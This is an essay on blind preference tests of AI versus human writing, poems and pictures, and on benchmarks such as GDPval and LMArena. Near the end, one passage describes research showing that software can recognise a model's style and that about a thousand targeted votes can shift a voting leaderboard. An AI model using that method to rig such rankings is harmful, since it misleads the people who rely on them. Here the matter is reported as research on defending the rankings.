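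Haverals and Martin's science-fiction passage also showed no penalty for the AI label. Readers chose GPT-4's version 61% of the time with true labels and 55% with reversed ones, the opposite of the overall pattern. Only about 30 people judged that passage in each condition, so the difference could easily be chance. Together with the result about aliens, it hints that readers may more readily accept an AI as the author of stories about strange worlds.

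First-person narration has turned out to matter less than early results with poems suggested. In the March 2023 experiment with poems, the penalty for enjoyment depended on whether the poem was in the first person. A later experiment with stories found only weak signs of this effect for enjoyment and none for quality or creativity. Raj and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference: the texts were different, ChatGPT had improved, and in March 2023 it was still a novelty.

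The human label varies between studies too. In the experiment with poems, the alternative to ChatGPT was "a poet", and in several later ones it was "a participant in a prior study". A poet sounds more skilled than an anonymous participant, so part of any preference for the poet could be respect for expertise. Queneau's name could have had an even stronger effect on readers who knew it. To check for this, Haverals and Martin repeated their test with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and got much the same result, but they used only AI models as judges. Nobody knows how much of the 13.7-point gap among people came from Queneau's reputation. Some of the gap would probably remain without his name, since readers in Raj and colleagues' experiments also rated work lower when it was credited to ChatGPT than when it was credited to a stranger with no reputation.

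There is little sign so far that attitudes have changed since those experiments ended in June 2024, even though more people have become used to AI. Haverals and Martin's experiments ran until the spring of 2025 and still found a clear effect.

### Bias or legitimate judgment

Researchers and critics disagree about whether the penalty is a mistake. Il Foglio uses the phrase "aesthetic prejudice" for the idea that a story gains value from the life and work behind it. Haverals and Martin use the term "attribution bias". The argument for calling the penalty a mistake is that the words are the same under both labels, so a rating of the words should be the same too. A common view in creativity research supports this, holding that creativity is a quality of the work itself and that a judge should ignore who made it. The literary critic Roland Barthes argued in "The Death of the Author" (1967) that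 authorship shouldn't settle what a text means.

The opposing view is that readers respond to the act of writing as well as to the words. Readers of a first-person poem about a father's death normally assume that the poet, or someone the poet has imagined with care, felt this grief. If a language model wrote the poem, nobody felt it, and a reader who then finds the poem less moving has learned something relevant. Haverals and Martin cite older experiments that fit this view. People found the same metaphors more meaningful when told they came from a famous poet rather than a computer program, and they understood satire better when they knew what the author intended. Knowing about the author can therefore improve a reader's understanding, which is hard to call bias.

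Raj and colleagues' experiments count against one version of this defence. If readers objected mainly to an AI describing experiences it never had, the penalty should be much larger for first-person texts and for stories about people. But first-person narration made little consistent difference, and readers penalised stories about animals about as much as stories about people. The results fit a defence based on effort better. Readers who value the work put into a text have the same reason to mark down an AI's story whether it is about animals or people, and perceived effort accounted for the penalty at least as well as anything else in the data. But effort is a reason to admire the writer, and it's less clear that it should raise a rating of the story's quality.

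Whether a label's effect counts as bias therefore depends largely on what the researchers ask. If they ask "How much did you enjoy it?", knowing the source may really reduce the reader's enjoyment. But the author's identity has no bearing on the answer to "Which passage better matches the Cockney style?" Haverals and Martin's experiment provides some of the best evidence for the bias view because its question left little room for authenticity or effort to matter. Ratings of creativity fall in between, since people disagree about whether the word describes a product or the process behind it.

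Even on the Cockney question, a reader who can't tell which of two passages is the better imitation could reasonably use the label as a clue and guess that an established author did it better than GPT-4. If readers were reasoning this way, the label should matter less when they can check the answer for themselves.

One exercise comes close to testing whether labels matter less when readers can check the text for themselves. It is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation follows the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 readers chose GPT-4's version. With the labels reversed, only 6 of 33 did, so Queneau's name didn't make it more popular. The numbers are too small to show that the false label made it less popular. But the result is about three standard errors below the average label effect, which would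 be unusual even for the most extreme of 30 exercises. Readers who could count the letters seem to have relied on the text.

If labels work as clues, readers who follow them are reasoning well, but their choices are less useful to researchers. A researcher testing whether GPT-4 can match Queneau learns little from raters who already assume it can't.

The writers in the MFA experiment reacted differently when they learned the source after choosing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, the January 2026 companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, describes interviews in which the researchers told the writers that they had preferred AI excerpts. The news shook their confidence in their own taste and led them to question what good writing is. By doubting themselves, they treated their blind choice as evidence about quality. They could instead have decided that an excerpt was worth less because nobody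 had struggled over it. However, the interviews cover a small group of people with careers at stake, and ordinary readers might have changed their minds about the text.

If the penalty is a bias, a blind test is the best measure of quality, and the judges of a writing competition should not know which entries are by AI. If the penalty is legitimate, a blind test leaves out part of what readers value, just as a blind tasting leaves out whether a coffee is fair trade. The test still measures how good the text seems on its own, so someone who holds this view can accept that GPT-4's passages won 55% of blind choices but deny that readers would be better off with GPT-4's book.

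Ratings under reversed labels show how large the label effect is. On either view, they don't measure what people want, because those readers were told the wrong source. A publisher deciding whether to sell openly labelled AI stories should look at ratings under true labels, because the penalty will affect sales whether or not it reflects prejudice. A developer who wants to know whether a new model writes better than the last one should hide the source from raters.

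## What blind raters guess about the source

Raters can still form a belief about the source when researchers hide it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that Amazon customers come to suspect that a book is AI-generated without being told by a label, and readers in a blind test can do the same. A blind test may therefore still contain some of the bias against AI work that it is meant to avoid.

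### ChatGPT's poems and famous poets

The best-known evidence comes from two experiments in Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). Porter and Machery took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, excluding each poet's ten most popular poems. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and used its first five attempts. In the first experiment, 1,634 people in the United States each read five poems by one poet and five imitations of that poet, and said whether a human or an AI had written each one. About 90% read poetry a few times a year at most.

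They were right 46.6% of the time. People who saw no difference between the two kinds of poem would have been right about half the time, and with 16,340 judgments the shortfall is too large to be chance. It also held up when Porter and Machery allowed for differences between individual poems. Readers must have noticed something that set the AI's poems apart and attached it to the wrong source. The effect was small, though. Since each reader saw equal numbers of both kinds,

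share of AI poems judged human − share of human poems judged human = 1 − 2 × accuracy = 6.8 percentage points

Readers who reversed all their answers would still have been right only 53.4% of the time.

In the second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems, five by AI and five by poets, on 14 qualities. The researchers told one group that poets had written all ten, told another that an AI program had, and told a third nothing about the source. On overall quality, rated from 1 to 7, the third group gave the AI's poems an average of 5.30 and the poets' 4.18. Across all three groups, each of the AI's poems scored higher than any of the poets'. But the group told that the poems were human work gave ratings 0.81 points higher than the group told that they were AI work. If the label affects both kinds of poem equally, labeling each poem correctly would cut the AI's overall lead from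 about 1.0 points to about 0.2.

Porter and Machery suggest that readers expect to like human poems more, so when they find the AI's poems easier to follow and like them better, they take this as a sign that a person wrote them. Readers explaining their guesses used phrases like "doesn't make sense" 144 times about the poets' work and 29 times about ChatGPT's. Once a statistical model took readers' ratings into account, the AI's poems were no longer more likely to pass as human. Readers may also have assumed that AI is bad at rhyme, although the evidence for this is weaker. In fact, 89% of ChatGPT's poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the poets'.

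A study of a newer model found a similar result in Czech. For *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.5 add a stanza to each of 16 Czech poems, then showed 126 people a mix of these stanzas and the poets' own. Readers identified the source correctly 45.8% of the time overall and 40.2% of the time for contemporary poems. Most of the contemporary poems were in free verse, while GPT-4.5 often rhymed.

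The computer scientist Ernest Davis rejects the word "indistinguishable" in the title of Porter and Machery's paper. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, gives a rule that sorts about 88% of their poems correctly. It attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, which inflates that figure, but the rule also classed 85% of 702 poems in an anthology as human. The poems can therefore be told apart, although Porter and Machery's readers failed to do so. Davis expects that people who first saw five examples of each kind would score very high.

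Davis also found that ChatGPT had copied some lines. One of its Chaucer imitations is the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one of its Dickinson poems begins with a whole stanza of hers. Readers had good reason to answer "human" for those poems, but there are too few of them to explain the overall result.

Another objection is that most of the chosen poets didn't write for a mass audience. Davis thinks Longfellow, Frost or Edna St. Vincent Millay might have pleased the same readers more.

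### Unsigned poems in the 1920s

Longfellow and Millay both appear in a much older blind test, which Davis compares with Porter and Machery's. The critic I. A. Richards gave unsigned poems to audiences made up mostly of Cambridge students of English, and collected their written comments a week later. Richards (1929), in *Practical Criticism*, reports that readers very rarely recognised an author. He also removed clues to when the poems were written. He modernised John Donne's spelling, for example, and disguised a reference to war in a poem by the clergyman G. A. Studdert Kennedy. These are the results for seven of the 13 poems:

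| Author | Favourable comments | Unfavourable comments |
|---|---|---|
| J. D. C. Pellew | 54% | 31% |
| G. A. Studdert Kennedy | 53% | 42% |
| Edna St. Vincent Millay | 52% | 35% |
| Gerard Manley Hopkins | 31% | 59% |
| John Donne | 30% | 42% |
| D. H. Lawrence | 19% | 66% |
| Henry Wadsworth Longfellow | 5% | 92% |

Richards calls these figures rough estimates and warns against relying on them. Still, they show that blind readers preferred minor poets to Donne and Hopkins with no AI involved, so a famous poet's loss to ChatGPT may reflect how people read blind as much as how well ChatGPT writes. The figures give Davis's suggestion mixed support. Millay did well but Longfellow came last, although students in the 1920s may have had quite different tastes from Porter and Machery's participants.

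Richards concluded that much of the admiration for Milton or Shelley is for their reputation rather than their poetry. But he also described many of his readers as bewildered when they didn't know a poem's author, period or school. They were used to having this information, and its absence made them less prejudiced but also worse at reading.

### Favourite pictures

The largest set of guesses about AI work comes from a 2024 test by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked his readers to say whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. Human artists had made 24, from Renaissance paintings to digital illustrations, and AI had made 26. He made the test hard by leaving out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands and human pictures with obvious giveaways.

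Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60% for telling AI art from human art. People relied heavily on style, tending to judge nineteenth-century-style paintings human and digital images AI, although each style contained roughly equal numbers of human and AI pictures. They judged every Impressionist picture human except the one by Gauguin, which was the only one a human had painted. The two pictures most often chosen as favourites were AI-made.

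In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the responses of all 11,123 people, 9,152 of whom had named a favourite picture and judged its source. These people judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, Chen and colleagues found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The link was about equally strong for AI-made and human-made favourites, and it appeared for all 50 pictures.

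Among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% had an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those who did thought a person had made it.

Chen and colleagues also reanalysed the answers of the 230 people whom Porter and Machery had told nothing about who wrote the poems. For each extra point a reader gave a poem, the chance that they judged it human was 11.5 percentage points higher. This relationship was almost the same for ChatGPT's poems as for those by human poets.

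That slope is steep enough to explain the below-chance accuracy. These readers rated the AI's poems 1.12 points higher than the poets', which at that slope would mean about 13 more "human" judgments per hundred. They actually judged 61% of the AI's poems and 55% of the poets' to be human, a difference of six per hundred. On this rough calculation, readers who liked both kinds equally would have guessed slightly better than chance.

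### Why liking and guessing go together

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations, which can all be true at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that a person made a work makes people like it more | A stronger link among people who dislike AI art | 24.8 points among those most negative about AI art, 16.6 among those most positive |
| People treat their liking as evidence of a human maker | A link even among people who like AI art, some of whom cite beauty or feeling as a reason | 16.6 points among the most positive; people who cited such merits answered "human" 80% of the time for pictures and 90% for poems |
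| Some other impression, such as a sense of intention, raises both | Depends on the impression; recognising famous works would produce a link only for human works seen before | An equally strong link for AI works, and among people who had seen none of the pictures before |
| People try to give consistent answers | A link whichever question comes first | A link in both orders |

In the poetry study, the label changed ratings by 0.81 points, close to the 0.89-point gap between poems a reader judged to be human and poems the same reader judged to be AI. This fits the first explanation, but two effects of similar size can have different causes.

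Treating liking as evidence can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks that half the pictures are human, and expects to love 10% of human pictures but only 2.5% of AI ones. For a picture that this person loves,

chance that it is human = (0.5 × 10%) / (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.5%) = 80%

The reasoning is sound, but people are wrong to expect to love so few AI pictures. Someone who expected to love both kinds equally often would stay at 50%. People who dislike AI art presumably expect to love less of it, so this explanation also predicts a stronger link among them. The difference between 24.8 and 16.6 points therefore fits the first two explanations equally well. However, few people described reasoning from merit. Chen and colleagues found words for beauty, emotion or meaning in only 1.7% of the explanations for pictures and 8.5% of those for poems.

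The order of the questions doesn't show which explanation is right either. In the picture test, people named a favourite after making all their guesses, so they could have chosen among the pictures they already believed human. Readers of the poems rated each one before guessing, which seems to favour the explanation that they treated liking a poem as evidence about who wrote it. But the consent page had told them that the study was about perceptions of authorship, and after the first poem they knew that a question about the source would follow, so they may have suspected a source before giving a rating. In an older experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, 65 people were randomly assigned to rate images before or after classifying them, and the order made no difference, which is compatible with all four explanations.

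To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change how much people like a work without changing the work itself. Chen and colleagues propose building on the finding that people in a good mood report being more satisfied with life, unless someone points out what caused the mood. If viewers use their pleasure as evidence of a human maker, pointing out an unrelated source of that pleasure should weaken the link between liking a work and guessing that a human made it, but the link should change little if belief drives liking.

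### Do preferences follow from guesses?

Read argues that blind preference tests often measure which text readers think is human. On his account, readers first decide this from the style and then prefer the text they chose, so the AI wins because people mistake its clean, smooth prose for a person's. The link between liking a text and guessing that it is human fits this account, but other results count against this being the main reason for the AI's lead.

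Porter and Machery told two groups that all ten poems had the same kind of source. Readers who believed this had no reason to rate some poems higher for sounding human. Yet the published averages imply that these groups still rated the AI's poems about 1.0 points higher than the human poets' poems, almost as large a lead as the 1.12 points among readers who were told nothing. Wrong guesses about the source can explain very little of that 1.12-point lead. The AI's poems got "human" judgments only six percentage points more often, and if believing a poem is human raises its rating by 0.81 points, the difference adds about 0.05 points to the AI's average.

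The picture test also fits Read's account poorly. People judged 42% of the AI pictures and 63% of the human ones to be human-made. If they had picked their favourites at random from the pictures they judged human-made, about 42% of the favourites would have been AI-made, but 55.6% were. Almost a quarter of people chose a favourite they believed an AI had made.

Guesses could matter more when readers choose between two texts and know that one is by AI, as in the Times quiz. Haverals and Martin's win rates for GPT-4, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with reversed ones, allow a rough estimate. If guesses work like labels, and a share *a* of readers guess correctly, then

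AI's win rate = 47.8% × a + 61.5% × (1 − a)

| Readers who guess correctly | AI's win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 61.5% |
| 40% | 56.0% |
| 50% | 54.7% |
| 60% | 53.3% |
| 90% | 49.2% |

When half the readers guess correctly, the effects of right and wrong guesses cancel out. Accuracy of 40%, about the lowest in the studies above, adds little more than a percentage point to the AI's win rate. Read's mechanism could therefore decide a close result like the Times quiz's, but it can't easily produce a large AI lead. This estimate assumes that a guess sways a reader as much as a printed label does. The effect would be smaller if readers were unsure of their guesses, and could be larger if they strongly disliked prose that sounds like a chatbot.

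Read also predicts that tastes will shift. As readers come to associate smooth prose with AI, they may start to prefer clumsier or stranger writing because it seems human. The table shows how this could lower the AI's results without any change in the texts, because more readers guess the source correctly. The expert readers in the MFA experiment, who tended to reject recognisable AI prose, may already have been doing something like this. A blind win rate from 2024 may therefore be out of date even for the same model and passages.

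### Checking the blinding

Researchers can ask raters what they believed, but a question about AI can itself create suspicion. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, therefore saved the question until all the ratings were done. The 214 participants each rated four posts for trustworthiness and transparency, with instructions that didn't mention AI. They then saw the posts again and said whether a human had written each one without AI. They were right 49% of the time, and when unsure they tended to assume that the author was human. The AI's revisions had no detectable effect on either rating.

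After every poem, Porter and Machery asked readers to guess whether a person or an AI wrote it, so readers gave only their first rating before seeing the question. Marklová and colleagues asked for the guess before the rating. Their readers liked the stanzas they believed were human much more than those they believed were AI, but the researchers say they can't tell whether the guess influenced the rating or the reverse.

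An open-ended question can show whether raters suspected AI. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, the researchers asked people who had just compared moral arguments which group of people they thought had written them. AI had written half, but only seven participants (2.5%) suggested a non-human source. Most guessed undergraduates. Knowing that AI is involved may affect raters' judgments. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe they are seeing a mixture of human and AI work. Any test that announces such a mixture may create the same conditions.

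A single accuracy figure may not show what raters believed. Joos and colleagues showed each person three AI-altered posts and one human post. With that mix, someone who always answered "human" would be right 25% of the time, and someone who always answered "AI" would be right 75% of the time, even if neither could tell the posts apart. The percentages of AI works and of human works that raters judged to be human are more informative.

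Researchers can also report ratings separately for people who guessed AI and people who guessed human, but these breakdowns are easy to misread. Suppose 100 people rate an AI story and 100 others rate a human story. In each group, half give the story a 6 and half give it a 4. Beliefs about the source have no effect on the ratings, but 80% of those who gave a 6 then guess that a human wrote the story, and 80% of those who gave a 4 guess AI.

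| Raters included | AI story | Human story | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Those who guessed correctly | 4.4 | 5.6 | −1.2 |
| Those who guessed wrongly | 5.6 | 4.4 | +1.2 |

The stories did equally well, but a researcher who kept only the raters who guessed wrongly, on the grounds that they were "truly blind", would report a large win for the AI. Dropping those raters instead would produce an equally false win for the human. Both methods select raters partly by how much they liked the story.

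Comparing only raters with the same belief doesn't solve the problem. If 70 people instead of 50 had given the AI story a 6, its true lead would be 0.4 points. Among raters who believed a human wrote their story, the lead would be only 0.2, because most people in that group liked what they read, whichever story it was.

For the same reason, accuracy well above 50% doesn't prove that raters recognised the AI while rating. If the AI's stories are worse and people guess "AI" for whatever they dislike, they will often be right. Drug trials have a similar problem, since patients who recover tend to guess that they received the drug.

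The result for all raters should therefore remain the main one, with the breakdown by guess included to describe who believed what. A researcher who wants to know how human the works look can ask a second group to guess the source without rating anything. Those guessers have no earlier ratings to stay consistent with, and the first group can rate the works without being asked about the source.

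## Human-preference tests of AI models

Companies that build AI models also measure them with blind comparisons. Some of these tests compare a model's work with a person's, so the result can support a claim about humans. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, compares models with office professionals. Other tests, including preference leaderboards such as LMArena, compare models only with each other.

### How GDPval works

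The test in *GDPval* covers 44 occupations in nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. The 44 include lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors.

OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, accepting fewer than 10% of applicants, and had them build tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the deliverable that the professional produced, such as a legal brief or a slide deck. In one task, the concierge of a private golf club in Hawaii must write an illustrated guide to taking reservations. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation. The published tasks have a median working time of five hours.

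A model receives the same request and files and produces its own deliverable. Other professionals from the same occupation then read the request and rank the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Every model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 judgments per model.

| Published | Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
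|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| 2026, conference poster | Best model at the time | about 74% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The first figure, 47.6%, is from the original paper, but is inconsistent with its statement that models matched or beat the professionals in "just over half the tasks". The second figure is from a 2026 poster on *GDPval* by the same researchers, and the rest are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI doesn't state there who graded the newer models' work, so the graders may not have been the same kind of people as in 2025. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by less than two points, but the margin of error could be as large as five points if OpenAI used the 220 public tasks.

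OpenAI's later launch pages have no newer figure of this kind. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, gives only a rating against other models, and the evaluation tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, omit GDPval. The company still uses the test internally. In December it published *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), which relates GDPval gains to how much business customers use its models. The correlation across 19 types of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). This accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments, and with only 19 of them, the correlation could easily be due to chance.

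### Counting ties

All the percentages in the table count a tie as a success for the AI. On this measure, two equally good professionals would each score more than 50% against the other. If they tied in a share *t* of comparisons and split the rest evenly, each would score

(1 − t) / 2 + t = (1 + t) / 2

If 20% of comparisons are ties, a model that wins as often as it loses will win or tie 60% of them, but the poster treats 50% as parity. A model that won 35% of comparisons, tied 20% and lost 45% would score 55%, above the poster's parity line, even though graders preferred the human's work more often.

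OpenAI didn't separate wins from ties in April. The next table shows how many outright wins two of the results would contain under different assumptions.

| Assumed share of ties | Claude Opus 4.1: wins | Claude Opus 4.1: losses | GPT-5.5: wins | GPT-5.5: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.6% | 52.4% | 79.9% | 15.1% |
| 20% | 27.6% | 52.4% | 64.9% | 15.1% |
| 40% | 7.6% | 52.4% | 44.9% | 15.1% |

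Claude Opus 4.1 lost to the professionals more often than it won, regardless of how many comparisons were ties, so the results at the time didn't support the headline of Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). GPT-5.5 won more often than it lost unless about 70% of its comparisons were ties, which is hard to believe, so it is fair to conclude that graders preferred its work to the professionals' overall. But the claim "GPT-5.5 beats professionals 85% of the time" still overstates its win rate by the percentage of comparisons that were ties.

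Readers can easily miss that GPT-5.5's 84.9% score on GDPval includes ties. OpenAI labels the figure "wins or ties" in its table but writes only that GPT-5.5 "scores 84.9%" in the text, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* repeats the number without mentioning ties. The research organisation Epoch AI shows the win rate by default on its GDPval page and offers wins plus ties as an option.

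### One professional's file

Each GDPval task has only one human deliverable, made by one person, so a win doesn't show that the model can beat the best in the profession. Suppose a model's work is better than 80% of the deliverables that qualified professionals would produce for a task. Its chance of beating the best of five randomly chosen deliverables is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten, the chance falls to about 11%.

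*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a test for the company Mercor that compared Claude Opus 5 with twelve junior accountants on simplified accounting tasks. The accountants averaged about 37% accuracy, with the best results around 90%. Claude scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. The test measured accuracy, so the scores don't depend on raters' taste. But it didn't compare Claude with more senior accountants, such as partners at a firm, and the tasks were well defined.

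GDPval's tasks are well defined too, which probably helps the AI. In a real job, people often have to find out what a client wants and where the data is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out hints such as where to find particular figures, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on talking to colleagues or using a company's own software. The design does give the humans one advantage, because the professional who made the deliverable had also written the request and so knew exactly what it meant.

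When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with "catastrophic" making up about 3% of all ratings. In another 23%, the new expert judged GPT-5's work better than the human's.

For an employer, the time needed to check the AI's work matters as much as its win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The saving is

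speed-up = H / [M + R + (1 − w) × H]

Professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but with a win rate of 39%, it made them only 1.12 times as fast, because they had to review all of its work and redo most of it. By the same calculation, a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% would make them about 2.3 times as fast, if review takes as long as before and a tie counts as good enough. The calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that a reviewer misses, and the fact that a manager would often review a human's work too.

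### Formatting and recognisable style

Claude Opus 4.1's lead in 2025 came partly from how its files looked. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it did especially well on layout and other visual qualities, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) lists Claude's win rate as 48% for PowerPoint files, 46% for PDFs and 45% for Excel files, but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 reached 22%. Lawyers and sales managers produce different mixes of files, so some of the gap may reflect the tasks rather than the formatting.

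A second experiment better isolates the effect of formatting. The researchers gave GPT-5 a general instruction to convert its files to images, look at them and fix any layout errors. The instruction eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, reduced the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%, and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. Much of that gain probably came from presentation, since an instruction about layout gives a model no new knowledge of law or nursing. The graders weren't wrong to reward presentation, because clients care about it.

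Style can also reveal the source. OpenAI removed model names from the file names but did not edit the files' contents. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Some graders could therefore have known which file was the AI's. If professionals mark down work they believe is by AI, as readers of fiction do, the models' true results would be somewhat better than those published. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report asking graders to guess the source, so the size of this effect is unknown.

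Two experts who judged the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Two people choosing at random would agree about 50% of the time. The experts' agreement is therefore roughly as strong as that of the MFA writers who judged prompted AI prose, even though accounts and engineering drawings have more right and wrong answers than fiction does.

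### Ratings from votes between models

LMArena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is also known simply as Arena, collects votes from anyone who visits its website. A visitor types a request and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can choose one, call a tie or say that both are bad, and then learns the models' names. From many such votes, the site calculates a rating for each model. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

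P = 1 / [1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400)]

The scale comes from chess. For a 100-point lead, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, and 1 / 1.56 is 64%.

| Rating lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

A model can therefore rank several places above another and still lose nearly half of their direct comparisons, if many models have similar ratings.

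The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave the expected win rates unchanged, so a rating of 1,500 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of quality. The votes would look the same whether the top model was worse than a competent student or better than any professional. In *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, Arena's top 20 models only matched a general sample of American adults. To compare models with people, the site would have to enter people's answers in the contest. The option "both are bad" does give some information about absolute quality, but LMArena's published code counted it as an ordinary tie.

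### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA is a version of the GDPval test that ranks AI models against each other, although its name suggests a comparison with professionals. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the models on OpenAI's tasks with its own software. AI graders then compare the results in pairs, and the firm rates the models on the scale used for chess players. The ranking doesn't use the professionals' deliverables.

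Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (February 2026) ranks that model first, with a rating of 1,633 and an expected win rate of over 85% against its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. Under the rating formula, 85% corresponds to a lead of about 300 points. The win rate is close to GPT-5.5's 84.9%, but GPT-5.5 was compared with professionals and Sonnet 4.6 with an older model.

GDPval-AA ratings can't be converted into results against people. In July, OpenAI listed ratings on the second version of GDPval-AA for two models whose work had also been compared with that of professionals.

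| Model | Wins or ties against professionals | GDPval-AA v2 rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 1,494 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 962 |

If the results against professionals were ordinary win rates, GPT-5.5 would be about 300 rating points above the professionals and Gemini about 125 above them, a gap of about 175 points between the two models. On GDPval-AA, GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 531 points, which implies that it would win more than 95% of their direct comparisons. The two tests differ in their ties, graders and software, and the GDPval-AA ratings don't show where a professional would rank.

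Newer models don't always rate higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA, so Sol would win about 56% of their comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task compared with Sol's 45, which may explain the drop. The firm once included GDPval-AA in its main index of model intelligence, but its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the test among the additional evaluations.

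### What sways voters

LMArena's voters choose their own questions, which makes the test realistic, but they are not a random sample of people who use AI. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. They also compared a small set of votes with the judgments of experts, who were graduate students told to verify facts. The experts agreed with the voters 72% to 83% of the time and with each other about 79% to 90% of the time, so the voters were somewhat noisier judges than the experts.

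Length and formatting influence the votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does style matter?*, estimated these effects on the same site by adding terms for style to the rating formula:

log-odds of choosing A = (quality of A − quality of B) + β × (style of A − style of B)

The researchers measured style by an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had at least eight times as large an effect as any kind of formatting. Between two equally good models, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other won about 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. When the researchers controlled for style, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena later made the corrected ranking its default.

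The style correction can take away credit for substance, because it treats all extra length as style even when an answer is longer because it contains more of what the user needs. It also can't adjust for traits nobody has measured, such as flattery or a cheerful tone.

LMArena also publishes a ranking for expert questions. Software selects requests that seem to need specialist knowledge, and the people who made those requests vote on the answers. They may well know more about the subject than the average visitor, but LMArena doesn't check their qualifications as OpenAI did for GDPval. The ranking is therefore closer to a test on harder questions than to an expert panel's judgment.

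Some voters may recognise a model by its style. LMArena discards votes if a model reveals its name, but this doesn't remove differences in style. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that software could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. In a simulation, about a thousand votes cast using this method were enough to change the ranking. Ordinary voters who aren't trying to manipulate the ranking are presumably much worse at recognising models, though a fan of one model only needs to recognise that one.

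### Testing several versions

Developers can also influence their rank by choosing which version of a model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that LMArena let some companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the result they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers argued that picking the best score inflates the ranking, because part of any high score is luck. To show the effect of luck, they entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

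LMArena replied that it publishes a rating only for the model a company releases, so companies can't simply report their highest test score. It also objected that the paper's simulation of the advantage assumed all the versions were equally good. LMArena compared this to calling it unfair that the basketball player Stephen Curry has a better shooting record than the average professional, when he may be a better shooter.

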